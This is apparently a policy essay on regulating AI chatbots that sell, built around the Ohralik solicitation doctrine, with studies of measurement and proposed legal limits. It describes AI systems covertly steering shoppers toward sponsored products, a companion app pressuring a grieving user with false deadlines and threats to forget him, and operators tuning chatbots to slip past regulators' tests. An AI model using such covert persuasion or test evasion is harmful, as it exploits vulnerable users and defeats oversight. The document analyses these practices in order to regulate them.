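People know that a visiting salesperson wants to sell them something, but they may not realize when an assistant's answers serve a commercial purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Advertising Is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster* warns that advertising inside an assistant's answers could maintain "the illusion of neutral helpfulness". Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) quotes the companion app Replika's promise to be "Always on your side", which few homeowners would believe from a roofer.

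Marshall noticed a related conflict in Ohralik's case. By telling Holbert that she could claim on the McClintocks' insurance, Ohralik risked setting his two clients' interests against each other. If roofers pay an operator for recommendations and its assistant advises homeowners, the operator has a similar conflict in every such conversation.

A chatbot earns no commission and can describe products neutrally if its operator instructs it to, as one version did in the book experiment. But the operator has its own financial interest.

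This reason applies about as much to a chatbot labelled as a sales agent as to a human salesperson. It applies more strongly to an assistant that claims to give impartial advice while selling, because the user has less reason to discount what it says.

### 7. There is usually no witness and no public record

Only the user sees a chatbot's messages, whereas anyone can see a billboard. Lachman argues that this makes AI persuasion hard for watchdogs to track. The messages may also differ from one customer to the next.

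A chat can leave an exact record of every message and when it was sent, which would have settled the dispute over what Ohralik's tape left out. Reliable logs would weaken Powell's argument about the difficulty of proof, but only if someone besides the operator can read them. Otherwise the operator controls the evidence, as Ohralik did with his tape, and could delete damaging conversations and produce the ones that help its case.

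A transcript may not be enough, either. Leonard's would show that the chatbot mentioned a midnight deadline, but not whether the price rose the next day or whether the operator had instructed the chatbot to threaten lonely users with the loss of their shared memories. An investigator would also need the price records, the chatbot's instructions and the facts stored about Leonard.

#### Who could read the logs

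The user could keep a copy of the conversation and show it to a relative or a lawyer. This would help Leonard if he regretted his purchase, but it would do little to help people who never realise that a chatbot has steered them.

An independent auditor could compare many conversations. If a chatbot told thousands of customers on different nights that a discount would end at midnight, the auditor would have reason to think the deadline was false. No single customer could discover this, and a witness to one of Ohralik's visits could not have made a similar comparison.

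Outsiders can learn something without logs by posing as customers, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. Testers can catch a tactic that an app uses on everyone, but they would struggle to reproduce Leonard's two months of confidences.

Letting outsiders read real conversations seriously compromises privacy. Leonard's log contains what he said about his dead wife as well as the sales pitch. FIRE, a free-speech group, warns that surveillance of chats forces people to either risk a visit from the police or give up useful AI tools. A law that sent every conversation to a state agency could do more harm than the selling it was meant to stop.

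Narrower access to the logs would reduce this loss of privacy. An operator could store them securely and release one when the customer complains or a court orders it. It could also give auditors a sample of sales conversations with the names removed. Leonard's case would still be difficult because the chatbot mixed the sales pitch with talk about his grief, and an auditor could hardly judge the pitch without reading about the grief.

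Someone also has to act on the evidence. Powell cited a study, chaired by the retired Justice Tom Clark, that found enforcement of lawyers' professional rules inadequate. A regulator that cannot keep up with complaints will gain little from a million transcripts unless it has software to search them for things such as offers that chatbots repeated after a refusal.

As long as only operators can read the logs, this reason applies to chatbots nearly as much as it did in Ohralik. It would be much weaker if outsiders had reliable access to the logs. Supporters of a preventive ban would then need evidence that the chatbots it covers usually do harm.

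### Five cases

Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* notes that the same system may be a search engine, a companion, an interface with a business or an agent that acts in the world. The seven reasons also apply differently to these uses, as five cases show:

- A law firm's AI voice telephones people the day after a car crash.
- A companion offers a paid plan to a bereaved user during a conversation that he started.
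- A shopping assistant that the user opened includes sponsored goods in its recommendations.
- A charity's chatbot sends the first message to past donors.
- A user asks an AI to argue against her political views.

The debate differs from the other cases because the user has asked for persuasion and knows she is getting it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates debate-style persuasion from covert steering in everyday advice. The debate would be more like the other cases if a hidden sponsor had chosen the AI's arguments.

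The table assumes that only the operator can read the logs. Its entries should not be added up as a score, because the Court in *Shapero* gave most weight to the pressure for an immediate answer and the lack of outside scrutiny.

| Reason | AI voice calling accident victims | Companion selling an upgrade | Shopping assistant with sponsored goods | Fundraising chatbot | Debate the user asked for |
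|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Immediate answer | Strong: she must respond or hang up | Strong if it sets a deadline | Weak: she can buy later | Moderate: it asks for a gift now, but she can reply later | Weak: she has nothing to buy or sign |
| 2. One side only | Strong during the call | Strong if it discourages outside advice | Moderate: she can check elsewhere but may not notice the bias | Moderate: she can check the charity before giving | Weak: she asked for the other side |
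| 3. Trained persuader | Probably strong, but the main experiments used text | Strong: he also trusts it | Strong if the operator tells it to sell | Strong | Strong |
| 4. Distress or inexperience | Strong | Strong | Weak for most users | Weak for most donors | Weak for most users |
| 5. Uninvited intrusion | Strong | Moderate: he invited company, not a sale | Weak if it keeps to what she asked for | Moderate: it writes first, but she can ignore it | Absent |
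| 6. Financial interest | Strong: the firm wants a fee | Strong: it also claims to be his friend | Strong: it advises and sells | Moderate: the money goes to a cause, though a paid fundraiser may also gain | Absent unless someone sponsors the arguments |
| 7. No witness or public record | Strong | Strong: the log is also very private | Moderate: outsiders can test it by posing as shoppers | Moderate: outsiders can test it by posing as donors | Weak: the chat is private, but there is no transaction to dispute |

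## Measuring undue pressure in a conversation

Suppose two roofing companies each have a chatbot that talks to 100 homeowners and sells 30 roofs. The first chatbot explains what hail does to shingles and leaves its offer open for a week. The second makes the same claims but tells everyone that the price goes up at midnight. When an investigator telephones the buyers the next day, one of the first company's customers wants to cancel, compared with nine of the second's. Both chatbots have the same persuasion rate, meaning the share of people who said yes, so that rate doesn't reflect the difference.

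An investigator who looked only at that rate would also miss what happened to the 70 people who refused. Some of them may have had to say no six times before the second chatbot dropped the subject.

Akbulut and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they tested Google DeepMind's Gemini. They called their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because people could have changed their minds for good or bad reasons, and they measured manipulation separately. They argue that manipulation always harms the process by which a person decides, even when it fails, because it is an attempt to bypass the person's judgment. If it succeeds and leaves the person worse off, the outcome is harmful too. The version of Gemini that used more manipulative tactics was usually no more successful, so harm to the process is a poor predictor of harmful outcomes.

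A case for undue pressure needs evidence about both the customer's decision and the chatbot's conduct. To study the decision, an investigator can compare the chat's effect with that of a written text, let people reverse their choice and see who does, or warn people beforehand and see who avoids the chat. To study the chatbot's conduct, the investigator can count refusals and code transcripts.

### Comparing the chat with the same claims in writing

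An investigator can measure what conversation adds by randomly dividing homeowners who need a roof into two groups. One group talks to the chatbot. Each person in the other group reads a chat that the bot had with somebody else, with the deadlines and requests for a decision removed. Everyone then decides whether to pay a deposit. If 30 per cent of the first group pay and 22 per cent of the second, the live exchange added 8 percentage points.

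Existing comparisons are less strict than this. The static message in the British political experiments had room for fewer claims than the conversation did. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group six cards with prewritten arguments, while Gemini could choose its own.

Even with matching claims, pressure would not explain the whole 8-point gap. A homeowner may pay because the chatbot answered a question about her insurance that nobody else had asked. A large gap is therefore a reason for the investigator to look more closely at the conversations. A gap near zero is more informative, since it suggests that the live exchange did little to win agreement. The claims themselves might still be false in both versions.

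### Letting people change their minds

To measure the reversal rate, someone other than the seller should contact each buyer a few days after the sale and ask whether she still wants the product. She should be able to withdraw without penalty, and she should have to answer yes or no, because many dissatisfied buyers never get round to cancelling.

The investigator can choose half of the buyers at random and tell them who paid for the recommendation and what the chatbot's instructions were. The other half get the same delay without this information. Buyers who withdraw without it have reconsidered on their own, and any extra withdrawals in the informed half come from the information.

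Salvi and colleagues ran their book-shopping experiment in January and February 2026. It included a debriefing but no delay, and participants chose between their book and a dollar both before and after the debriefing. The counts allow a more exact calculation than the overall percentages.

| What participants used | Kept the book at first | Then took the dollar | Share of keepers who withdrew | Switched from the dollar to the book |
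|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 133 of 402 | 10 | 7.5% | 5 |
| Chatbot that described every book neutrally | 122 of 403 | 14 | 11.5% | 1 |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 152 of 404 | 26 | 17.1% | 5 |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 155 of 400 | 23 | 14.8% | 3 |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 154 of 403 | 24 | 15.6% | 3 |

Among all participants, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points after a persuasive chat and 1.2 points after a search, a gap of about 3.8 points. The gap looks small because most participants had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. As a share of the people who had kept their book, the net fall was 13.8 per cent for the openly persuasive chatbot and 3.8 per cent for the search page.

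These figures understate how many people withdrew, because a few moved the other way and partly offset the withdrawals. The reversal rate was 17.1 per cent after the persuasive chat and 7.5 per cent after a search.

The search figure roughly indicates how common ordinary buyer's regret is. Nobody had persuaded those ten people to buy, although the page did list sponsored books first. An investigator who saw only the 17.1 per cent might attribute all of it to the chatbot, when perhaps 7 or 8 points would have occurred anyway.

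#### How many people a test needs

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of that size, at 80 per cent. With falls of 5 and 1.2 per cent, each group needs about 320 people.

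That estimate is too optimistic because it treats each fall as if people had moved in only one direction. People switched in both directions, which adds noise. Using the variation in individual changes for the openly persuasive chatbot and the search page raises the required sample to about 560 people per group. An investigator who could recruit only buyers would need about 180 per group to tell a reversal rate of 17.1 per cent from one of 7.5 per cent. But people who buy from a chatbot may differ from people who buy from a search page, so it is safer to assign people at random before they shop.

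#### Resentment at the debriefing

People may also withdraw because the debriefing annoys them. In the group with warnings and labels, 14.8 per cent of keepers withdrew, even though they could already have seen which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the debriefing told these people more than the labels had, since it presented the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation. Someone who hears that may take the dollar in protest, even if she still likes the book.

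The neutral chatbot did not argue for the sponsored books, yet 11.5 per cent of its keepers still withdrew. The difference between that figure and the persuading chatbot's 17.1 per cent could easily be due to chance. Across the whole groups, the falls differed by about 2 points, and detecting a gap that small would require roughly 2,200 people per group. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that a debriefing unsettles people who have shopped with a persuading chatbot more than people who have used a search page, but only weak evidence that persuasion was the cause.

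A useful check would compare people whose book was sponsored with people in the same group whose book was not. Both might resent the experiment, but only those with a sponsored book would have a choice to undo that they had been steered into.

### Warning people and seeing who stays away

If some people say yes mainly because they find it unpleasant to say no, we would expect them to try to avoid being asked. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) tested this with door-to-door fundraising in wealthy towns around Chicago. In 2008, solicitors approached 7,668 households on behalf of either a local children's hospital or an out-of-state hurricane research centre that most residents didn't know.

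Some households had no warning that a solicitor would call. Others found a flyer on their doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group's flyer also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and solicitors skipped the homes that ticked it. People who enjoy giving would be expected to make sure they are home, while people who would give only to escape an awkward moment would be expected to go out, not answer the door, or tick the box.

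Without a warning, 41 per cent of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that figure by about a tenth, and the flyer with the box reduced it by nearly a quarter. Between 10 and 12 per cent of households in the third group ticked the box.

The plain flyer did not reduce giving, perhaps because keen donors who stayed in offset reluctant ones who stayed away. With the opt-out box, the share of households that gave fell by 28 per cent for the hospital (from about 7 per cent of households) and by 40 per cent for the research centre (from about 5 per cent). Almost all of the fall was in gifts of $10 or less. Only one household gave by post or online, so people who avoided the solicitor were not just donating in a more convenient way.

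This result depends on statistical adjustment. In the raw figures, 7.9 per cent of households with the box gave to the hospital, compared with 6.8 per cent of those without a flyer. The fall appeared after DellaVigna and colleagues adjusted for solicitor, place and time. The adjustment was reasonable because they had not run every version in every period. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance when both charities are combined, but it could be for the hospital alone.

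#### Putting a price on saying no

DellaVigna and colleagues then estimated how much people disliked refusing. In their model, a person weighs the money she gives up against any pleasure she takes in giving and the discomfort of giving little or nothing to someone at her door. For a gift of *g* dollars, the discomfort is

*s*(*g*) = *S* × (10 − *g*) if *g* is less than 10, and zero otherwise.

*S* is the discomfort she avoids with each extra dollar. To put a dollar value on avoidance, the researchers offered other households up to $10 to complete a survey and measured how much more often people opened the door when the pay was higher.

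They estimated that the discomfort of refusing outright was equivalent to losing $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the research centre. For the hospital, *S* is therefore about 0.375, so each dollar given removed about 38 cents' worth of discomfort. Someone who did not care about the hospital at all would be better off refusing. In the model, pressure wins gifts from people who care a little, but it also hurts those who refuse, and a persuasion rate does not measure that harm.

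The estimated loss for the average household contacted was $1.10, while the hospital's campaign raised a net 24 cents per household. Half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the solicitor. The dollar amounts depend on the model, including its assumption that a $10 gift removes all of the discomfort, but the finding that people avoided the door doesn't depend on the model.

In a summary published by Oxford University Press (2012), the researchers expected similar results for telephone appeals and charity auctions, but less so for letters. A typed conversation with a chatbot might resemble either a telephone appeal or a letter.

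#### Running the test on a chatbot

Before a companion app makes a sales offer, its operator could tell a random half of users that the offer is coming and let them skip it with one tap. The investigator should compare total sales in the two groups, including users who skipped, because many of those users would not have bought anything anyway. If a fifth of the warned users skip and sales are barely lower in that group, most of those who skipped were uninterested. If sales are a third lower, some of the usual buyers would apparently have preferred not to hear the offer. A few of them might have been glad of the offer in the end, so the investigator should also test the same warning before a written offer and compare the two drops in sales.

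This method detects only pressure that people can foresee. Most readers in the book experiment did not notice that the chatbot was biased, so they would have had no reason to skip its advice. Leonard might not skip anything his companion said.

### Counting refusals

A person can close a chat window at any time, but she may first try to end the sales pitch politely. An investigator can measure how hard this is by having testers refuse an offer and counting how many times the chatbot repeats it. Testers should use several fixed replies, such as "no, thank you", "I want to ask my daughter first" and "I'm going to bed", and end each conversation after perhaps five refusals. They should repeat each conversation many times because the same chatbot may answer differently each time.

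The coders need to distinguish a refusal from an objection. A homeowner who says $14,000 is too much may welcome an offer of monthly payments. If she says she does not want a new roof and the chatbot offers monthly payments, it has ignored her refusal.

The goodbye studies came close to this measure by recording whether a companion discouraged a user from leaving and how long she then stayed. Akbulut and colleagues also mention DarkBench, a set of tests for manipulative design, including tactics for retaining users. DarkBench examines a single reply, so it can detect a plea to stay but can't count how many times the user has to refuse.

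A low count can be misleading if the operator trains the chatbot to accept every goodbye and then send a notification the next morning, so investigators should keep counting for several days. A high count doesn't always indicate undue pressure, since some friends enjoy long goodbyes. It is stronger evidence of pressure when each delay includes another offer.

### Coding transcripts for pressure tactics

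Transcripts can show how a chatbot won agreement if different readers find the same tactics in them. The signs of excessive persuasion in *Odorizzi* suggest some tactics to look for, such as insisting on an immediate decision and discouraging outside advice. Two coders should read the same sample separately, using written definitions, without knowing whether the customer bought anything. A coder who knows that Leonard paid at 11.53 may see more pressure in the earlier messages.

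The percentage of replies on which two coders agree can overstate how reliably they identify pressure. If each coder marked 10 per cent of replies as pressure at random, they would still agree on 82 per cent of replies, mostly ones that neither marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the coders each mark 10 per cent of replies and agree on 94 per cent, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.67.

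For the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues defined 11 tactics, and two researchers coded 75 product descriptions with an average kappa of 0.87. Three AI models then coded all 1,207 persuasive conversations, and a tactic counted only when all three found it. These results agreed closely with the human coding. But agreement between the human coders was lowest, at 0.67, for flat descriptions of rival books, one of the tactics most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book. Coders may find subtle tactics like this harder to agree on than obvious lies.

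Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics, including false urgency, false promises and making people doubt their own perceptions. They also used an AI judge, which they checked against more than 5,000 human annotations, but only on political conversations, so they did not use it for finance or health. A regulator would need to test the judge on roof sales before using it to examine them. Manipulation rates were higher when an AI played the customer than in conversations with real people, which is a reason not to rely entirely on simulated shoppers.

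Coders who use a list of unpleasant tactics will also miss pleasant ones. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the chatbot with a list of psychological tactics could have threatened or rushed people. In the shopping problems, it used urgency in only 3 per cent of replies and guilt in 2.4 per cent. It tried to make the person feel good in about 30 per cent of replies to shopping problems and nearly 46 per cent of replies to personal ones. Kindness is hard to code as pressure because it may be sincere or at least harmless, so coders should note what the chatbot asks for immediately after a kind remark.

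### Screening tools for older adults

Social workers face a similar problem when they suspect that someone is taking advantage of an older person. The *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)* (2016) is a checklist for staff of Adult Protective Services, the public agencies that investigate elder abuse. It covers the person's vulnerability, the influencer's power and tactics, and the result. The worker ticks the items that apply, gives examples and decides, without a total score, whether to refer the case for further investigation.

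Several items on the checklist would fit Leonard's conversation. He is grieving, and the operator could have known it. The chatbot used affection, pressed him during a period of distress and rushed him at an odd hour. It may also have made him distrust his daughter. The list of people with power includes a "predatory salesperson", such as a telemarketer. The last part of the checklist is harder to complete because the price may have been fair.

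Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) developed the checklist using four focus groups, a pilot by 15 staff and interviews with experts. They left tests of its reliability and validity to future work, according to the abstract of *Developing an undue influence screening tool for Adult Protective Services*. The checklist is therefore a sensible source of questions for coders but a poor basis for a pass mark.

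Researchers have tested some related scales more thoroughly. *Financial Stressors and Resources Associated With Financial Exploitation* describes a 17-item scale tested on 242 people, 78 of whom were confirmed victims of financial exploitation. Its accuracy score was 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen victim would have a more worrying result than a randomly chosen non-victim 82 per cent of the time. Another scale, tested in *The LFDSS Detects High-Risk Financial Decision-Making in Cognitively Vulnerable Older Adults* (Campbell and Lichtenberg, 2019), has questions about a particular financial decision. People with cognitive impairment were more likely than healthy people to score above the study's cut-off of five.

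These scales identify people at risk but do not establish that a seller pressured anyone. They will also produce many false alarms where exploitation is rare. Suppose a scale catches three-quarters of victims and wrongly flags a quarter of everyone else, which is roughly what an accuracy score of 0.82 allows. If 40 of a chatbot's 1,000 older customers are victims, the scale will flag 30 of them and 240 others. Weissberger, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hebrew version of the financial exploitation vulnerability scale*, add that victims often fail to report exploitation or report it inaccurately, so researchers may not know the true number of victims.

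The scales would be more useful for choosing whom to study. An investigator could measure vulnerability before the conversation and compare reversal rates between customers with high and low scores. An average for all customers would not show whether the chatbot causes many more reversals among vulnerable people.

### Contented victims

A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would see little sign that its chatbot was misleading customers, because a customer who never discovers she was misled may be perfectly happy. In the shopping problems set by Sabour and colleagues, 87 per cent of people who talked to the chatbot with only a hidden goal considered it helpful, even though it had led many of them to a harmful option, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral chatbot.

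Most of the other measures would miss this customer too. She has no reason to avoid the chatbot, refuse its advice or return the product after a few days. A full debriefing might help, but only if she learns from it that a better option was available.

The researchers could identify the harm because each problem had one sensible answer. Participants switched to that answer in 31.7 per cent of shopping cases with the neutral chatbot and about 5 per cent with the manipulative versions. Real purchases rarely have a single right answer, but an investigator can still check whether the customer paid more than the usual price or bought something she had said she didn't want.

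Regulators should be careful with this idea, because it lets them overrule anyone whose taste they dislike. If a buyer still wants the product once she knows who paid for the advice, what it left out and what the alternatives cost, her satisfaction is good evidence that the chatbot did not pressure her unduly.

### Operators who prepare for the test

Once a regulator publishes a list of forbidden tactics, sellers can train their chatbots to avoid them while pursuing the same goal. The book experiment, in which Salvi and colleagues told the models to hide their intent, gives some idea of what might happen. The extra personal appeals attached to sponsored books fell by about half and the flat descriptions of rival books almost disappeared, but participants still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance.

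An operator could prepare for the other tests too. It could make the written version as pushy as the chat to remove the gap between them. It could describe a sales call as "a special update" in the advance warning so that nobody opts out. To lower the reversal rate, it could have the chatbot send affectionate messages until the investigator calls.

The regulator, rather than the operator, should therefore write the comparison text and the warning, and it should change the testers' scripts without notice. It should also compare test results with samples of real conversations, in case the operator has a gentler version for testers. Operators will find it harder to prepare for several measures at once, especially when one is whether real customers want their money back.

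### Choosing a threshold

A reversal rate of zero would be an impossible standard, since 7.5 per cent of the people who kept a book from the search page also changed their minds. Any threshold needs a comparison, and human salespeople are an obvious one. The law lets people sell roofs in conversation, so a regulator has less reason to single out a chatbot if its customers regret their purchases no more often than a salesperson's do. Comparing the two on the same product, with the same follow-up, would also account for ordinary regret.

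But human salespeople can be a low standard. Complaints about doorstep sellers led to the Cooling-Off Rule, so a chatbot that matched them would hardly be reassuring. Salespeople are probably less persuasive when typing than at the door, so the same chatbot could look alarming compared with salespeople who type and harmless compared with those at the door. A chatbot that was no worse than a salesperson in each conversation could still do more harm in total, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

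The best way to decide whether a ban on live solicitation should extend to a chatbot is to test the same offer by letter, in a chat and in person. If reversals and avoidance in the chat are close to those for the letter, there is a good case for treating the chatbot as written advertising, but if they are close to those for the in-person offer, the state has a better case for treating it as live solicitation.

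The follow-up must be identical in each case. Direct sellers in 1981 reported that customers cancelled 0.3 per cent of contracts, far below the 7.5 per cent for the search page. This does not show that doorstep sales were gentler than searching for a book, because doorstep buyers had to initiate the cancellation themselves, while the readers only had to choose again when asked.

The regulator should also decide in advance how large a difference matters and how certain it needs to be. Suppose it had set a limit of five more withdrawals per 100 buyers than the search page produced. The openly persuasive book chatbot produced 9.6 more, which is over the limit. But the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 2 to 17, so the experiment was too small to prove a breach. Five extra withdrawals per 100 may be tolerable for a $7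 book but far too many for a $14,000 roof.

Some laws set a threshold that experiments can't directly test. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically inflict such harm on participants, so their study measured smaller effects. They add that small individual harms may become serious across a society. A regulator would have to combine the experimental results with evidence about what real customers lose.

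The regulator would also need to test the chatbot on the people who use it. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a pass in one country may be weak evidence of a pass in another. Groups within a country can differ too. If 3 per cent of a companion app's subscribers withdraw but 20 per cent of its recently bereaved subscribers do, the regulator should apply its threshold to the bereaved separately and recruit enough of them to get a clear result.

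## Choosing a limit that matches the conversation

Suppose nine of the second roofing company's thirty buyers want to cancel, and the number falls to one when its chatbot stops mentioning a midnight deadline. A rule against short deadlines would solve the problem. A ban on roofing chatbots would too, but homeowners could no longer ask the chatbot about hail damage. A regulator should therefore start with the narrowest limit that removes the pressure it has found, and try a broader one only if that fails.

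### Notice, a right to end the pitch and access to logs

Disclosure is the lightest limit. An operator can tell the user that she is talking to a machine, who pays for its advice or, in the strongest version, what its instructions are. This addresses a hidden financial interest (reason 6 in *Ohralik*) but not haste or distress. A disclosure takes the user a few seconds to read. Operators can evade the requirement by making the label faint or burying it in the terms and conditions, and even clear labels have done little in experiments. Disclosure is most useful for a shopping assistant that secretly favours sponsors. It would not have helped Leonard, because he already knew that the companion app wanted his $120.

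A duty to end on request would make the chatbot drop an offer when the user refuses it and end the conversation when she says goodbye. This would deal with intrusion (reason 5) and some of the pressure to answer at once (reason 1). It would barely restrict users, since a homeowner who changes her mind can bring up the roof again. Because the operator could otherwise have the chatbot return the next morning with a slightly different plan, the duty should last for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and cover everything the operator sells.

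Independent access to logs makes up for the lack of a witness (reason 7). It forbids nothing, but most other limits are hard to enforce without it. It also reduces privacy, especially for the people who confide most. An operator could avoid the logs by moving its sales pitch to a voice call that it does not transcribe, or to a pop-up outside the chat. A duty to keep records should therefore cover every offer, wherever it appears, along with its price and the instructions that led to it.

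### A pause before payment or a right to cancel

A pause would stop the seller from taking payment until, say, 24 hours after the buyer agrees. This addresses the demand for an immediate answer, and it also addresses one-sided advice (reason 2), because the buyer can call someone in the meantime. A pause would make no sense for a pizza order and would harm a homeowner whose roof is leaking, so it should apply only to expensive or recurring purchases, with an exception for emergencies.

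Sellers could easily undermine the 24-hour pause. They could let the discount expire during it, so the buyer pays more for waiting, or have the chatbot keep talking about the roof when she should have time to think. The price should stay the same during the pause, and the chatbot should not mention the purchase unless she does.

A cancellation right doesn't burden satisfied buyers, but few people use such rights, and a companion chatbot can keep persuading the user while he decides. A subscription that lapses unless he confirms it the next day would protect him better, though it would require one more tap. For a roof replacement, a pause is better than either because the old shingles are hard to put back.

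### Limits on where a chatbot may sell, and to whom

A rule against selling inside companionship or counselling addresses misplaced trust (reason 3), distress (reason 4) and the conflict between advising people and making money from them. It has a larger drawback, because a user may want to hear about a paid feature or ask a trusted companion which mattress to buy. Operators could try to avoid the rule by calling the companion a "lifestyle assistant", so the rule should depend on how people use the service as well as its name.

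A rule against uninvited contact with people in distress is the closest equivalent to the ban in *Ohralik*. It would stop a law firm's AI voice from phoning crash victims the next day. Some victims might then never learn that they had a claim, just as some of the women who answered Zauderer's advertisement might not have learned of theirs without it. The rule should therefore still allow letters and let victims open a chat themselves. It should also depend on a fact that an investigator can check, such as the date of an accident or a death, because a caller can always deny noticing distress. A firm might try to get around the rule by having victims tick a box in a towing company's app to invite contact. The British rule on investment promotions, under which accepting standard terms is not enough, would prevent most of this.

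A full ban on AI solicitation in a trade addresses all seven reasons by ending the conversation. But customers also lose the chatbot's useful answers and are left with human salespeople, who may be no gentler. A firm could evade the ban by paying an employee to press "send" on replies that an AI wrote. Such a ban makes sense only if even the politest chatbots in that trade usually harm their customers. The book experiment suggests otherwise, since most people who kept a book after a persuasive chat still wanted it once they knew about the promotion.

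### Figueroa's line between company and commerce

Figueroa (2026) gives the fullest defence of the rule against selling inside companionship in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*. He proposes separating commercial from non-commercial conversation and prohibiting undisclosed promotion in intimate exchanges. He argues from what people expect of a conversation. Someone who books a hotel through a chatbot expects it to sell and expects the company to check its answers, but someone who talks to a chatbot that imitates her dead mother expects neither. An advertisement therefore changes what kind of conversation she is having, even if every word of it is true.

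Figueroa's main example comes from researcher Claire Boine, who tried the companion app Replika in friendship mode. Within three minutes, after 16 messages, it told her it missed her and offered a selfie. It then showed a blurred, suggestive picture and invited her to pay for a subscription to see it clearly. Figueroa also imagines a companion that responds to a user's insecurity with sympathy and then recommends a beauty product, and another that imitates a dead relative and suggests things to buy in their memory. Each sale might be small, but he argues that the harm becomes serious across millions of conversations.

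Figueroa finds precedents in consumer law. A 2010 US statute restricts offers from a second company that appear just after an online purchase, when the customer thinks she has finished buying. In 1997 the FTC objected to cigarette advertisements that used a cartoon camel. European law treats a practice as misleading if it hides its commercial purpose and this is likely to affect the consumer's decision. In each case the setting made it harder for people to recognise a sales pitch. Figueroa thinks the FTC could write a similar rule for AI companions under its existing powers.

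The proposal is less clear about disclosed advertisements. In his abstract, Figueroa objects to undisclosed promotion, but he later suggests an amendment that would keep conversational interfaces free of any advertising inside the dialogue or in the chatbot's voice. A ban on undisclosed promotion would probably not cover Leonard's companion, which told him the price and asked him to pay. Even the Replika app's invitation to subscribe was openly promotional once it appeared, although the flirting that led up to it was not. The amendment would cover both, if an app's offer of its own upgrade counts as advertising.

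The wider version is also easier to attack. If companion apps cannot sell upgrades, they may charge everyone from the first day, which would exclude people who can afford only a free plan. Adults also buy things from people they confide in, such as hairdressers and personal trainers. And many conversations change subject, which makes it hard to say at which message an advertisement becomes improper. For example, a user who sees a roofer's advertisement may have asked a general assistant about a leaking roof, mentioned that her husband used to fix such things, and ended up talking about her divorce.

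These objections justify exceptions more than they defeat the idea. An app can state its prices on a plain page without having the companion plead for money. A hairdresser does not remember every conversation perfectly or use a record of the client's worst nights to time a sale. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* summarises the work of Clare Huntington, a family-law scholar, who argues that users become vulnerable through their attachment to a companion, and that the law already intervenes in human relationships to deal with imbalances of power. Her argument supports special rules for services that people use as companions more than it supports rules for a shopping agent to which somebody happens to mention a divorce.

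Figueroa presents his argument as a warning about the future, and he acknowledges that companion apps have not yet fully adopted conversational advertising. One researcher's experience with Replika cannot show how common such sales tactics are. A legislature could reasonably begin with the tactic that already exists, companion apps selling their own upgrades.

### What the law covers in December 2026

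Most American chatbot laws require notice, and those that limit pressure mainly protect children. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states and counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states.

Maine and New Jersey have two of the broader disclosure laws for commerce. According to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), Maine requires a business to tell consumers that they are not dealing with a human if they might otherwise believe they are, and a violation doesn't require proof that a consumer was misled. New Jersey requires notice at the start of any interaction in which a bot sells or advertises merchandise or real estate. Neither law limits how hard a business can press a consumer after giving the notice.

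California's SB 243 has applied since January. The text reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires companion apps to identify themselves as AI if users might be misled and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires break reminders and a limit on sexual content for known minors, but contains nothing about selling.

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that Governor Newsom signed California's SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, on 10 September. From July 2027, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from soliciting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). They must also stop it from discouraging breaks. Advertising in a child's chat must be labelled and may not use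 the child's personal information, but it may respond to an interest in a product that the child has expressed in that session.

SB 1119 could incidentally benefit adults, because an operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections for children. If the operator of Leonard's app chose the second option, the app's threat to forget him would probably break the law. But Leonard could not sue under it, because only a child or a parent can. If the harm they allege is financial, it must exceed $1,000. The civil penalties also depend on the number of children affected.

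Such limits are likely to face objections similar to those raised against this law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, describes broader bans on soliciting expenditures and on product advertisements during chats. Trade associations called the bill too prescriptive, and one group said the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The final law exempts operators with revenue below $500 million from independent audits until 2032. This helps small firms, but a small companion app can pressure each user as much as a large one can.

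Utah's law on mental-health chatbots comes closer to addressing the use of what people confide. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires clear labels on advertisements in the conversation and forbids suppliers from using what a person types to choose which product to advertise or to customise how an advertisement appears. A narrow exception lets them use what the user writes to decide whether to show him an advertisement for the chatbot's own upgrades, but not how to present it. If Leonard's app had offered help with a mental-health condition, it could have used his sleeplessness as a cue to offer him an upgrade, but it could not have tailored the pitch to his daughter's role.

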